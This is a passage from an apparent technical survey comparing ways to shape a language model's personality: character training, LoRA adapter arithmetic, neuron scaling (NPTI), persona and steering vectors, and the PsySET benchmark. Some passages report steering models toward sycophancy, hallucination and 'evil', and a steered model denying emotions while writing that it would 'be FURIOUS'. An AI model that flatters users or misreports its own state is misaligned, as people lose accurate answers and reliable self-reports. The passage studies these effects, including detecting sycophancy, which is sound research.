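In the third stage, the student produces its own training data. The researchers give it ten writing tasks, such as a letter to an older version of itself or an encyclopedia-style biography, and collect 1,000 responses to each. They also have two copies of the student talk to each other in character for ten turns, and repeat this 2,000 times. They then finish the training with SFT on these 12,000 texts. This stage is meant to let the student work out details of its character that the constitution never mentions. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that "Llama" stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

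The student can learn from text it could already write because it writes that text with instructions to reflect on itself, and the researchers again remove those instructions before training. The extra stage seemed to help. In 75% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, a judge model found the finished models' answers more coherent than those from models that had stopped after DPO.

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the character had changed as intended by observing which traits each model chose to express, rather than by giving it a questionnaire. They told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and answer an ordinary user's request without revealing which it had picked. A judge model then guessed the trait. From 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits using the Elo rating system from chess.

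Training strengthened the traits in the constitutions and weakened their opposites, even though the constitutions describe only what the assistant should be like. The three models began with fairly different preferences, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, which rose to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Some convergence is to be expected because all three learned from the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air. That model was also the judge, so it was scoring how well the others had picked up its own style. The researchers acknowledge that using models as judges risks circularity and call for human raters.

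### Adding, subtracting and mixing adapters

Fine-tuning is still open to Cho and Cheong's complaint that a trained character stays fixed until somebody retrains it. *PERSONA*, a 2026 paper that edits activations, describes fine-tuning as expensive and unable to capture how human traits shift and combine. A studio with fifty game characters would need fifty training runs, and another whenever a writer wanted to make a character slightly less gloomy.

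Advocates reply that the studio can train each trait once and do the rest with arithmetic on the weights. Sun and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea in 2025. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they subtracted the original model's weights from those of a model fine-tuned on a persona, then mixed such differences by merging models.

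Baines and colleagues applied the idea to the Big Five in *Persona Cartography* (July 2026). They trained ten LoRA adapters, an "amplifier" and a "suppressor" for each trait, for each of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used the Open Character Training stages with simpler constitutions, which describe the model as high or low on one trait and not varying on the other four.

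Baines and colleagues also had the teacher write the rejected answers. In the original method, the teacher writes the chosen answer and the student writes the rejected one, so the two differ in the trait and in everything else that sets the two models' writing apart, such as length or layout. Baines and colleagues report that their change isolated the trait better and made the effects of amplifiers and suppressors more clearly opposite.

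All ten adapters worked on Llama 3.1 8B, the model the researchers tested most fully. Each one changed its own trait more than any other, both on a multiple-choice questionnaire and in written answers scored by LLM judges, which the researchers had calibrated against a human-validated panel. The adapters also had some unintended effects, and even a control adapter trained to leave all five traits alone changed the model's behaviour somewhat.

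The arithmetic uses the LoRA formula with one term for each adapter:

*W′* = *W* + *s₁*·*B₁A₁* + *s₂*·*B₂A₂* + …

Take a single weight with the value 0.50. Suppose the extraversion amplifier adds 0.04 to it and the conscientiousness suppressor subtracts 0.02. The developer can then produce several characters without any more training:

| Character | Extraversion amplifier | Conscientiousness suppressor | New weight |
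|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Extraverted | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Slightly extraverted | 0.5 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Introverted | −1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Extraverted and careless | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |

The software does the same for every weight that the adapters cover. Because a neural network has many non-linear steps, halving the change in every weight may not halve the change in character, so the effect needs to be tested by experiment.

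Baines and colleagues found that trait expression mostly rose steadily with the scale, and that the effects of several adapters approximately added up. When they applied the conscientiousness suppressor and the extraversion amplifier together, the model's score on each of those two traits was close to its score with the relevant adapter alone. The effects on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism were harder to predict.

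The adapters also worked at negative scales. This was tested on Gemma 3 27B, whose responses become increasingly frustrated when it has to work on impossible problems over several turns. The neuroticism amplifier made the frustration worse and the suppressor reduced it. Applying the amplifier at a scale of −1 had much the same effect as the suppressor. This is consistent with the adapters' weights, where every amplifier pointed in a broadly opposite direction to its suppressor. In principle, one adapter per trait could therefore replace each pair, so five would be enough instead of ten.

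The adapters may not need to be large, either. The researchers trained them at rank 64 and then reduced their rank. Trait expression stayed strong even at rank 1, where *B* is a single column and *A* a single row. A rank-1 adapter for the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix above has 8,192 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

The main limit is how strongly adapters can be applied before the model's general performance drops. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers combined five adapters, one for each trait, at random strengths and tested the model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Scores tended to hold up when the strengths totaled about 2 or less, but a drop became much more likely above that. The exact threshold depended on which adapters were combined. Larger models' scores fell much less.

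A total strength of 2 is a tight limit for a complete personality. Setting all five traits leaves an average strength of only 0.4 for each. If each trait can take five values (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), there are 3,125 possible profiles, but only 581 have strengths that add up to 2 or less, ignoring the signs. The limit easily allows a character with one or two strong traits, but not one with five. The figure of 2 is a rough one, from one exam and one fairly small model.

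Adapter arithmetic therefore removes much of the rigidity that fine-tuning is criticized for. The criticism that it is expensive still partly holds, because someone has to produce the constitutions, answer pairs and reflections, and train each adapter. Baines and colleagues got essentially the same adapters with a different teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing the student was harder in one extreme case, a model trained only on text from before 1930. The method failed until they rewrote the constitution and the requests in the language of the period, and even then only some of the adapters worked.

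Each adapter is also a set of changes to one particular model's weights. It is an open question whether an adapter would still work properly if further fine-tuning gave that model a very different personality. A studio that moves its fifty characters to a new model can reuse its prompts and test them, but it will probably have to train its adapters again.

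## The case for internal intervention: scaling neurons and adding vectors

A studio that edits activations doesn't have to train its fifty characters. It can run one copy of the model and apply each character's settings while the model writes. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sees this as the main attraction, because a company could serve many users with different tastes from a single set of weights.

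An edit lasts only while the software applies it, so a tutor could be cheerful while greeting a pupil and neutral a sentence later when marking the essay. The model still reads the cheerful greeting, though, because it stays in the conversation. Developers can also switch off a LoRA adapter, so the advantage of an edit is mainly that they don't have to train an adapter.

The strength of an edit is set by a number, whereas a prompt usually relies on words such as "very" and "a bit". *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) lists fine-grained control, on-demand changes and interpretability among the advantages over prompting and fine-tuning. Its method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers look for features that correlate with a Big Five trait and turn those up or down. This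 method requires training the autoencoder, while the simpler methods need only counts and averages of the model's activations.

Advocates can also argue that internal edits work where training makes an assistant resist prompts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering vectors amplified behaviours such as hallucination and sycophancy more effectively than prompts did, although whole identities were harder to steer. Neuroticism is the obvious Big Five trait for testing this argument, because developers train assistants to sound calm.

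### Finding the neurons that go with a trait

Deng and colleagues published their method, neuron-based personality trait induction (NPTI), in October 2024. It starts with prompts, for which ChatGPT wrote descriptions of people at both poles of each trait and about 36,000 questions per trait. The questions combined behaviours from a 300-item personality questionnaire, such as visiting new places, with everyday topics such as technology and the arts. The model under study answered the questions in character, for example once as an extravert and once as an introvert.

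While the model writes, the software checks the value of every neuron at every token. A neuron counts as active when its value is above zero. Its firing probability is the share of generated tokens at which it is active, and the method compares this share between the two poles:

*δ* = Pr(active | high pole) − Pr(active | low pole)

A neuron that is active for 62% of the tokens in the extraverted answers and 32% of those in the introverted answers would have a *δ* of 0.30. A neuron that mostly handles grammar should be active about equally often in both, so its *δ* should be near zero. Deng and colleagues assign a neuron to the high pole if its *δ* is above 0.10 and to the low pole if it is below −0.10, and they leave the rest alone.

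One neuron identified for agreeableness is number 12,975 in layer 15. Most of its values were above zero when the model played an agreeable person, and slightly below zero when it played a disagreeable one.

The search selected around 20,000 neurons per trait in LLaMA-3-8B, out of roughly 460,000. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed counts, from 10,278 for high conscientiousness to 31,790 for low openness. Probably not all of these neurons have much to do with personality. Extraverted answers probably contain more exclamation marks and talk of parties, so neurons that respond to either could pass the test. The test can also miss relevant neurons because it measures only how often a neuron is active, not how strongly. A neuron that is always active, but twice as strongly in extraverted text, has a *δ* of zero.

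### Turning the neurons up and down

To make the model more extraverted, the software changes each neuron's value at every token according to its *δ*:

| Neuron's *δ* | New value |
|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | old value + *γ* · *a₉₅* · *f*(*δ*) |
| Below −0.10 | old value or zero, whichever is lower |
| In between | old value |

The strength *γ* is the same for all neurons, and Deng and colleagues set it to 1.4 for LLaMA-3-8B. The number *a₉₅* is the neuron's 95th-percentile activation, a level it normally exceeds only 5% of the time. This scales the push to each neuron's usual range. The weight *f* gives a larger push to neurons that separate the poles more clearly:

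*f*(*δ*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|*δ*| − 0.15)))

For a neuron with an *a₉₅* of 2.0, the largest possible push is 1.4 × 2.0 = 2.8. The actual push is about 2.29 if the neuron's *δ* is 0.30, which makes *f* about 0.82, and about 1.12 if *δ* is 0.11, which makes *f* about 0.40.

| *δ* | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 2.69 |
| 0.11 | 0.40 | 1.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| −0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
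| −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

To make the model more introverted, the software swaps the roles, pushing up the low-pole neurons and capping the high-pole ones at zero.

These are strong interventions. Deng and colleagues say that using *a₉₅* respects each neuron's upper bound, but at *γ* = 1.4 it scales the push without limiting it. Any neuron with a *δ* above about 0.24 gets a push larger than its own *a₉₅*, as in the first row of the example. The cap on opposing neurons doesn't depend on *γ*, so to return the model to normal, the developer has to stop applying the rule rather than just set *γ* to 0.

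Deng and colleagues chose these settings using scores for the trait and for fluency. Raising *γ* made the trait stronger but the text less fluent, so they took the *γ* with the highest trait score among those that kept fluency about level with ordinary prompting. Lowering the 0.10 threshold, which brings in more neurons, involved the same trade-off. Removing the weight *f* hardly affected the trait scores but made the answers less fluent for most traits, which suggests that the neurons with a small *δ* also have many other functions. NPTI's published scores are therefore the best it achieved under a fluency limit, and a developer who accepted less fluent text could get a stronger trait.

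### How NPTI compared with prompts and fine-tuning

In the main test, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answered situational questions, and its scores for the two poles of each trait were added to give a total out of 10. If the judge treats the poles as exact opposites, a method that did nothing would score about 6, because an answer rated 4 for extraversion would get 2 for introversion.

Deng and colleagues compared NPTI with a one-adjective prompt, a P²-style description prompt, supervised fine-tuning and two other internal methods, PAS and ActAdd. PAS uses questionnaire answers to find the attention components most closely related to a trait, then adjusts them. ActAdd, an early form of vector steering, uses a pair of opposing prompts to change the residual stream at one layer.

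| | One adjective | Description | PAS | ActAdd | NPTI | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 6.31 | 9.21 | 6.93 | 8.52 | 8.50 | 9.66 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.24 | 9.24 | 6.69 | 6.61 | 9.25 | 9.23 |
| Extraversion | 9.50 | 9.46 | 7.57 | 8.84 | 9.86 | 9.86 |
| Agreeableness | 9.72 | 9.68 | 6.48 | 8.20 | 9.64 | 9.87 |
| Neuroticism | 7.18 | 9.54 | 6.98 | 8.90 | 9.92 | 9.42 |
| Average trait score | 8.39 | 9.43 | 6.93 | 8.20 | 9.43 | 9.61 |
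| Average variance | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.71 | 2.10 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Average fluency | 9.94 | 9.92 | 9.94 | 8.87 | 9.86 | 9.84 |

NPTI came close to fine-tuning without any training, which is the result its advocates stress. It also had the same low variance, meaning the trait's strength differed little from one answer to the next. But its average trait score was the same as the description prompt's, which a developer can write in a few minutes. NPTI did better on extraversion and neuroticism, the description prompt did better on openness, and the two were nearly tied on the other two traits.

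Small gaps in this table mean little, because scores can change from one run to the next. When Zheng and colleagues ran the two prompts again on the same model and benchmark, the one-adjective prompt averaged 8.69 and the description averaged 9.35. The openness score with one adjective rose from 6.31 to 7.42. They copied NPTI's trait scores from the original paper, so their table doesn't independently confirm those scores.

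The five human judges ranked the top three methods close together. The average ranks, where lower is better, were 2.27 for NPTI, 2.32 for the description, 2.37 for fine-tuning, 2.79 for one adjective and 3.40 for PAS. The judges didn't rank ActAdd. NPTI led most clearly on neuroticism, where it averaged 1.85, against 2.28 for the description and 2.60 for fine-tuning. On openness it ranked behind both, averaging 2.48 against 2.13 for the description and 2.12 for fine-tuning.

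A tie with the description prompt makes sense, given how the method finds its neurons. The software records what the model does when it reads a description of an extravert, then reproduces part of that without the description. This doesn't teach the model more about extraverts, but it can push the model further than the description did, and it seems to have done so on neuroticism. That result fits the argument about resistance from training, although one trait on one small model is weak evidence.

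Prompting also needs no preparation, while NPTI's search takes about an hour per trait. That is still less than half the time fine-tuning takes, and the edit barely slows the model's answers. PAS was much slower, at 2.02 seconds per answer. The edits did weaken instruction-following, lowering IFEval scores by up to 5.4 points.

The results on three other models are more favourable to NPTI overall, though less consistent. These are averages over the five traits:

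| Model | One adjective | Description | NPTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.55 | 8.27 | 9.47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.91 | 8.86 | 9.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.98 | 7.41 | 8.22 |

On Qwen, NPTI beat both prompts on every trait. On Mistral, it scored lower than the single-adjective prompt on agreeableness (7.43 against 8.46) and conscientiousness (8.01 against 8.41), and its average lead was small. Deng and colleagues adjusted *γ* for each model but don't report similar tuning of the prompts.

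NPTI did less well in an outside test. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, ran it on Llama 3.1 8B and scored interview-style answers to a questionnaire from 1 to 5. Agreeableness moved only between 3.0 and 4.2 over the whole range of *γ* they tried, while their own method of scaling weight differences moved it between 1.1 and 4.9.

### Adding a direction to the residual stream

A steering vector changes the residual stream directly, so researchers don't need to pick out individual neurons. The method is based on the idea that a concept such as extraversion corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of activations. Lambert traces this idea back to Word2vec, an early system that represented words as vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a result close to "queen".

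Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky were among the first to apply this to personality, in *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024). They computed vectors for 179 traits in a version of Llama 3 8B without the usual safety training. For each trait, they had the model answer 1,500 everyday requests with and without a system prompt describing the trait, then took the difference between the average activations. Traits with similar meanings, such as "introverted" and "solitary", had similar vectors.

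Chen and colleagues automated the process in *Persona Vectors* (July 2025). As Lambert describes it, a developer supplies only the name of a trait and a short description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". A strong language model then writes pairs of system prompts, one meant to bring the trait out and one meant to suppress it. The model under study answers under both kinds of prompt. At a chosen layer, the software averages the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers of each kind. The persona vector is the difference:

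*v* = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

To steer the model, the software adds a multiple of this vector at every token:

*h* → *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the residual stream at that layer and *α* is the steering coefficient. A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative *α* weakens it.

In Llama 3 8B these vectors have 4,096 numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the average activation is (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) in anxious answers and (1.0, 0.5, 0.0) in calm ones. The vector for anxiety is then (1.0, 0.0, −1.0). If the residual stream at some token is (0.3, 1.2, 0.4), steering with *α* = 0.5 changes it to (0.8, 1.2, −0.1). The middle number stays the same because its average is the same in anxious and calm answers. With *α* = −0.5 the result is (−0.2, 1.2, 0.9), which should make the answer calmer.

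Developers can also use persona vectors to predict how strongly a trait will appear in an answer, by measuring how far the activations at the last token of the prompt point along the vector. This could let them catch a sycophantic reply before the model writes it. They can use the same measurement to find training examples that are likely to shift a model's character.

Developers can also add a trait's vector during fine-tuning to prevent that trait. Suppose the training data contain a lot of flattery. If the vector already makes the model flattering, training needs to change the weights less in that direction. When the developer removes the vector afterwards, much of the flattery should disappear. Vectors also provide a way to measure a trait, which prompting and fine-tuning do not, and this may be a better argument for them than steering is.

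Chen and colleagues' main examples were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, none of which is a Big Five trait. Lambert reports that Feng and colleagues later used the same procedure to compute ten vectors, one for each pole of each Big Five trait. The vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" had a cosine similarity of −0.84, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Subtracting the vector for one pole is therefore similar, but not identical, to adding the vector for the other.

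A vector's content also depends on the examples used to compute it. Allbert and colleagues' prompt for introversion told the model to refer often to its enjoyment of "quiet and alone time", so the vector may capture a topic of conversation as well as a manner. Their "shy" assistant answers a request for a marketing strategy with stammering and nervous laughter. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, instead used 5,000 high and 5,000 low dialogues per trait from BIG5-CHAT, which Li and colleagues had built for fine-tuning. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used descriptions and trait scores for 406 fictional characters.

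A vector that detects a trait well may still be poor at producing it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) summarizes a Big Five study by Frising and Balcells as finding that the directions worked as probes but were weaker for steering. Extraverted text may differ from introverted text in many ways that result from the trait, and adding those differences to the model's activations won't necessarily make it behave like an extravert.

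### A vector compared with a set of neurons

Neurons also write to the residual stream, so the two kinds of edit are related. In the models that Deng and colleagues used, the output of a feed-forward layer is a sum over its neurons:

output = Σ *nᵢ* · *gᵢ* · *rᵢ*

Here *nᵢ* is the value of neuron *i*, which NPTI changes. The vector *rᵢ* is part of the model's weights, so it is the same for every token. The layer computes the multiplier *gᵢ* from the same input as *nᵢ*, and it changes from token to token. Raising a neuron by 2.29 therefore adds 2.29 · *gᵢ* · *rᵢ* to the residual stream.

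A steering vector adds the same numbers at every token, whatever the model is writing about, while NPTI adds thousands of small vectors whose sizes depend on the text so far. This could help the trait fit the context, but it also makes the effect harder to predict. When *gᵢ* is negative, raising the neuron pushes the residual stream the opposite way from when it is positive.

Vectors are simpler to handle than NPTI's neuron lists. A vector for one layer of Llama 3 8B is 4,096 numbers, and flipping its sign reverses the direction of steering. NPTI requires a list of tens of thousands of neurons, with a *δ* and an *a₉₅* for each, and reversing the trait means swapping two sets of neurons.

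Zheng and colleagues combined the two approaches in DPN-LE. They compute the average difference between high-trait and low-trait text for every neuron, as one would for a steering vector, but apply it only to neurons where the difference is both among the largest in the model and large compared with the neuron's normal variation. For example, if a neuron averages 0.8 in anxious text and 0.2 in calm text, and its values typically vary by 0.5, the standardised difference is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, which passes a threshold of 0.8. If its values typically vary by 1.0, the standardised difference is only 0.6 and the neuron is excluded.

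DPN-LE keeps about 700 neurons per pole, some 97% fewer than NPTI selects, and its search needs only 1,000 pairs of examples per trait. On the same benchmark, DPN-LE averaged 9.11 for traits and 9.08 for fluency, compared with 9.43 and 9.86 for NPTI. So most of NPTI's neurons seem unnecessary for producing a recognisable trait, but editing fewer of them didn't make the text more fluent. Zheng and colleagues mainly aimed to protect the model's reasoning.

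In Deng and colleagues' comparison, ActAdd scored lower than NPTI on both traits and fluency. This is weak evidence that scaling neurons works better than adding the vectors of 2025 and 2026, because ActAdd takes its direction from opposing prompts without the averaging over many answers that later methods use.

### Choosing where to intervene

Researchers must also choose the layer at which to add a vector. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) warn in *TopoSteer* that steering at the wrong layer can be worse than not steering at all. Early work chose the layer by trial and error. Allbert and colleagues used layer 18 of Llama 3 8B for all 179 traits because it seemed to have the biggest effect. Chen and colleagues tested the layers for each trait and kept the one where steering worked best.

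NPTI edits every layer because no small group of layers did as well as all of them together. Looking for the layer where a trait shows up most clearly would be quicker, but that layer may not have the most influence. Most of the neurons that Deng and colleagues found were in the deeper layers, towards the end of the model, but when they edited one layer at a time, or five in a row, the middle layers had the most influence on agreeableness and neuroticism. This may be partly because a change in the middle of the model passes through many more layers before it reaches the output.

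Bhandari and colleagues choose which layers to steer by testing where a very weak vector most affects the model's output. For each trait, they add the vector at one layer at a time while the model reads neutral prompts. They record how much the next-token probabilities change and how often the most likely token changes. The layer with the largest effect becomes the fixed choice for that trait. At run time, the software also finds the layer with the largest effect on the user's prompt and steers at both, with a weight of 0.8 on the fixed layer and 0.2 on the one chosen for the prompt.

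They tested each part separately by measuring the gap between high and low steering on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged over the five traits:

| Model | Fixed layer only | Prompt's layer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.47 | 0.98 | 2.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.06 | 1.80 | 2.80 |

The gain on Llama is surprisingly large for a second layer with a weight of only 0.2. For neuroticism, the prompt's layer alone gave a gap of 0.2 and the fixed layer alone gave 1.75, but together they gave 3.0. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that a small change early in an answer grows as the model continues from its own text. They also found that steering became much weaker when the prompt's layer had a weight above 0.3. They chose the weights from experience rather than theory. The gain on Gemma was much smaller, which suggests that the benefit depends on the model.

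Their measure also has a weakness, because it records how much the output changes whether or not the change relates to the trait. A layer where any disturbance scrambles the text would score well. Bhandari and colleagues check separately that the vector points towards the right pole, and they limit its strength to protect fluency. Even so, one of their answers for low conscientiousness starts with a suggestion to "just wing it" on an essay and breaks down into half-finished complaints.

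Later work lets the location depend more on the input. *Where to Steer* (2026) points out that most methods use the same layers for every input, and instead predicts the best single layer for each one. *IDEEA* (2026) steers a small number of attention heads (subunits of a layer's attention part), which rarely sit in the same layer. It also adapts the direction to the input. It sorts activations into clusters, each with its own direction, and can use the direction of the cluster nearest the current activation.

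*Beyond Static Personas* (2026), which used Deng and colleagues' dataset, counted trait neurons separately for different topics and found that their distribution across early, middle and late layers varied by topic. A single list of neurons or a single best layer is therefore an average over topics, and may suit some conversations better than others.

Nguyen and colleagues keep one layer for all inputs but try to find it without any test runs. For each pair of examples, they subtract the activation without the target behaviour from the activation with it. At each layer, these differences form a cloud of points. Earlier methods check how well a layer separates the two kinds of text, or whether the differences point the same way. TopoSteer measures how far the cloud extends, using the total length of the shortest network of straight lines that connects all the points. Nguyen and colleagues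 report more effective steering than with the earlier measures on several models and tasks.

A way to find the layer with little compute would be useful because developers have to find it again for each model. Models differ in depth, as Bhandari and colleagues note, so layer 18 may be past the middle of one model and well before the middle of another. The vector doesn't transfer either, so a developer who switches models has to extract it again.

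## Which method expresses a trait most strongly, and why the answer depends on the test

Prompting, fine-tuning and internal intervention have each performed best or nearly best in a study. Those studies used different models, questions and scoring, so their results can't be compared directly. A fair ranking needs all the methods tested on one model and scored the same way. Banayeeanzade and colleagues attempted this in October 2025 with PsySET, a benchmark in which each steered model takes three personality tests. The ranking of the methods changed from one test to the next.

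### What PsySET compares

The PsySET benchmark covers three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction to act out the trait, a few-shot prompt, and a P²-style description that merges the examples into a paragraph. For internal intervention, the researchers add a steering vector either at every layer or in a narrow band of middle layers. For fine-tuning, they train LoRA adapters with SFT or DPO. They didn't test neuron scaling, so their results don't show how NPTI ranks.

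Their steering data for the Big Five consists of statements that a model accepts or rejects. In one example, the user asks for a yes or no answer to whether the model agrees with "I hate new ideas and artistic things", and an assistant high in openness answers "No." The example never names the trait, so a fine-tuned model has to show it without the label that Li and colleagues kept in BIG5-CHAT. But the example looks much more like a questionnaire than a conversation, which matters when comparing the methods.

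The three tests ask for increasingly indirect evidence of a trait:

| Test | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MPI | Picks how accurately a statement such as "You are annoyed by others' mistakes" describes it | 1 to 5, from the option chosen |
| TRAIT | Answers a question about an everyday situation in one sentence | 1 to 5, from a GPT-4o judge |
| LingProf | Writes a short essay, story or diary entry | 0 to 1, from a classifier of writing style |

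Jiang and colleagues introduced the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI). In a typical TRAIT situation, someone has lost their keys just before an important meeting. The judge sees a high-scoring and a low-scoring sample answer, then rates the model's answer. Many situations are requests for advice, so the judge has to infer the assistant's personality from what it recommends. An outgoing assistant that sensibly tells a shy user to take things slowly would get a low mark for extraversion.

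LingProf has a bigger problem because its classifier, trained on human essays, correctly identified the writer's trait level in only 61% of the essays held back from training. Guessing would give about 50%. Averaging over many essays reduces random errors but can't correct a consistent mistake, such as treating every exclamation mark as a sign of extraversion.

### Extraversion under three tests

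The most complete results are for extraversion. Before comparing the methods, Banayeeanzade and colleagues set each one to the highest strength that didn't degrade the text. They plot the results without numerical scores, so readers can see how the methods rank but not the exact gaps between them.

| Method | MPI questionnaire | TRAIT situations | LingProf style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | Strong | Nearly every answer at 5 out of 5 | Widest high–low gap of any prompt |
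| Vector, narrow band of layers | Behind prompting | Matches or beats the best prompt | Matches or beats the best prompt |
| SFT and DPO | Strong | Weak | Weak |

Someone who used only the questionnaire would conclude that fine-tuning works well and might not try vectors, but they would conclude the opposite if they used either of the other tests.

The training data probably explains much of this. An MPI answer is a choice between five set phrases, so training a model to accept or reject similar statements can change that choice directly, even if the model's other writing stays the same. To do well on TRAIT, the model has to turn a general preference for company into a suggestion about a particular party. In an essay about a journey, nothing prompts it to show the trait. The poor TRAIT and LingProf scores are therefore evidence against fine-tuning on yes-or-no statements, but much weaker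 evidence against fine-tuning on thousands of dialogues.

The vectors seem to have come from the same statements and still changed behaviour and style, which counts in their favour. A direction that separates "yes, I like parties" from "no, I don't" may capture something more general than the two answers.

The few-shot result is less impressive than its top marks suggest, because even a very sociable person sometimes recommends a quiet evening, and an assistant that never does is a caricature. The top marks also make the comparison with vectors less informative, because the scores can't distinguish between two methods that both get a 5, however different their answers are.

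The questionnaire result for SFT is also inconsistent. The main account describes SFT as strong on MPI for extraversion, while the appendix describes it as notably weak. The appendix experiments used a different judge and a lower quality threshold, so the two accounts may describe adapters trained for different lengths of time. SFT's weakness on behaviour and style holds whichever account is right.

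Prompted models can show a similar gap. The traits of Cho and Cheong's characters were clear on a questionnaire but hard to see in conversation. A good questionnaire score is therefore a reason to test a character's ordinary answers too, whichever method produced the score.

### The other traits, and models that start near the limit

Prompting expressed the five traits most strongly on the questionnaire, followed by SFT and vectors. Vectors did poorly on agreeableness. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that the vector made the model's tone warmer without reliably making it commit to helpful or generous behaviour, which the items measure. A user might still find such an assistant friendlier, so the result depends partly on how agreeableness is defined.

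TRAIT was the hardest test. Prompting still came first, followed by vectors in a narrow band, but neuroticism and agreeableness were hard to shift even with strong prompts. The researchers think this is because developers train assistants to be calm and agreeable, which leaves little agreeableness for a prompt to add and makes anxiety harder to induce.

Some sample answers from the vector-steered model show how small the effect can be. One user asks what to do about Taden, who isn't doing his share of a group project. The unsteered model recommends a private conversation, and the model steered towards low agreeableness gives almost the same advice. The high-agreeableness model recommends a respectful talk. Another user, anxious about work, asks whether to start learning a language. The high-neuroticism model suggests dealing with the stress first, but the low-neuroticism model also suggests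 waiting until the user feels "more stable and confident".

The extraversion samples differ more clearly, but only when the model is steered toward introversion. When the question is how to approach a colleague at a party, the unsteered model's answer already includes a friendly smile and a warm greeting, and the extraverted model's answer is much the same. The introverted model's answer is to approach "quietly and unobtrusively" and wait for her to speak. These are single examples, and the one-sentence limit leaves little room for personality, but they illustrate why users may find it hard to notice an average shift on a five-point scale.

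In writing style, extraversion was the easiest trait to change and openness the hardest. Extraversion has fairly reliable markers, such as verbs about social activities and energetic adverbs. The unsteered models already scored near the maximum for openness, probably because their training favours abstract, exploratory language. A method may fail to raise openness on LingProf because the score had little room to rise, so lowering openness is a better test of how well a method steers that trait.

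### What the emotion results add

PsySET also tests whether models can be steered towards emotions such as joy and anger. Most of its published numbers come from those experiments, which it repeats on all four of its models. It reports no such repetition for personality. Traits are lasting dispositions rather than passing states like emotions, so the emotion scores can't replace the missing trait scores. They still help explain how a test can favour a method.

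The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The second column shows the share of open-ended answers that a judge assigned to the intended emotion. The third shows how often the model picked that emotion from a list when asked about its current state.

| Method | Open answers | Self-report | Coherence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 87.3% | 100% | 4.3 |
| Vector in layers 16 and 17 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 3.9 |
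| Vector in all layers, coefficient 0.55 | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.0 |
| Vector in all layers, coefficient 0.80 | 92.4% | 33.8% | 1.7 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 3.8 |

For emotion, SFT did better on open answers than on self-report, the reverse of its result for extraversion. The emotion model was trained on neutral sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, so that "Just going about my day" became a complaint about having to deal with nonsense. The extraversion model was trained on yes-or-no statements, which are closer to questionnaire items. Other differences between emotions and traits could be responsible, but the pattern fits the idea that fine-tuned models do best on tests that resemble their training examples.

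When the vector was applied to all layers, the model could sound emotional while denying the emotion. In one answer, it wrote that it had no feelings, but that if it did, it would "be FURIOUS". A judge reading the full answer would notice anger that a multiple-choice test would miss.

In the two all-layer rows, whether the vector beats the best prompt on open answers depends on the coefficient. At 0.80 the vector wins, but coherence falls to 1.7 out of 5, which is close to nonsense. At 0.55 it loses by almost 15 points. Without a rule about coherence, a researcher could report either setting and reach opposite conclusions about the same vector.

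### Comparing methods at equal coherence

Banayeeanzade and colleagues dealt with this by excluding any method whose text averaged below 4 out of 5 for quality. They lowered the threshold to 2.5 for the appendix experiments because the cheaper judge gave lower quality scores. A threshold removes the worst text, but a method that barely passes can still be compared with one whose text is nearly perfect. If the first expresses the trait more strongly, it may do so by making the writing worse.

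Heyman and Vandeputte (*Steer Like the LLM*, 2026) used a stricter rule and compared methods at the same coherence. They had a judge rate each steered model's coherence from 0 to 100, raising the steering coefficient when coherence was above the target and lowering it when coherence was below. They then estimated the trait score at the target from the nearest results on either side. For example, if a vector scores 70 for the trait at coherence 82 and 80 at coherence 78, the estimate at coherence 80 is 75.

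They did this for two targets, a fixed coherence of 80 and the average coherence of the prompted model's answers. The second target allows a direct comparison with prompting, because an ordinary prompt has no coefficient to adjust and so has a score only at its own coherence.

The traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the three from Chen and colleagues' work on persona vectors, rather than the Big Five. Sycophancy partly overlaps with high agreeableness, but an agreeable person can still tell friends when they are wrong.

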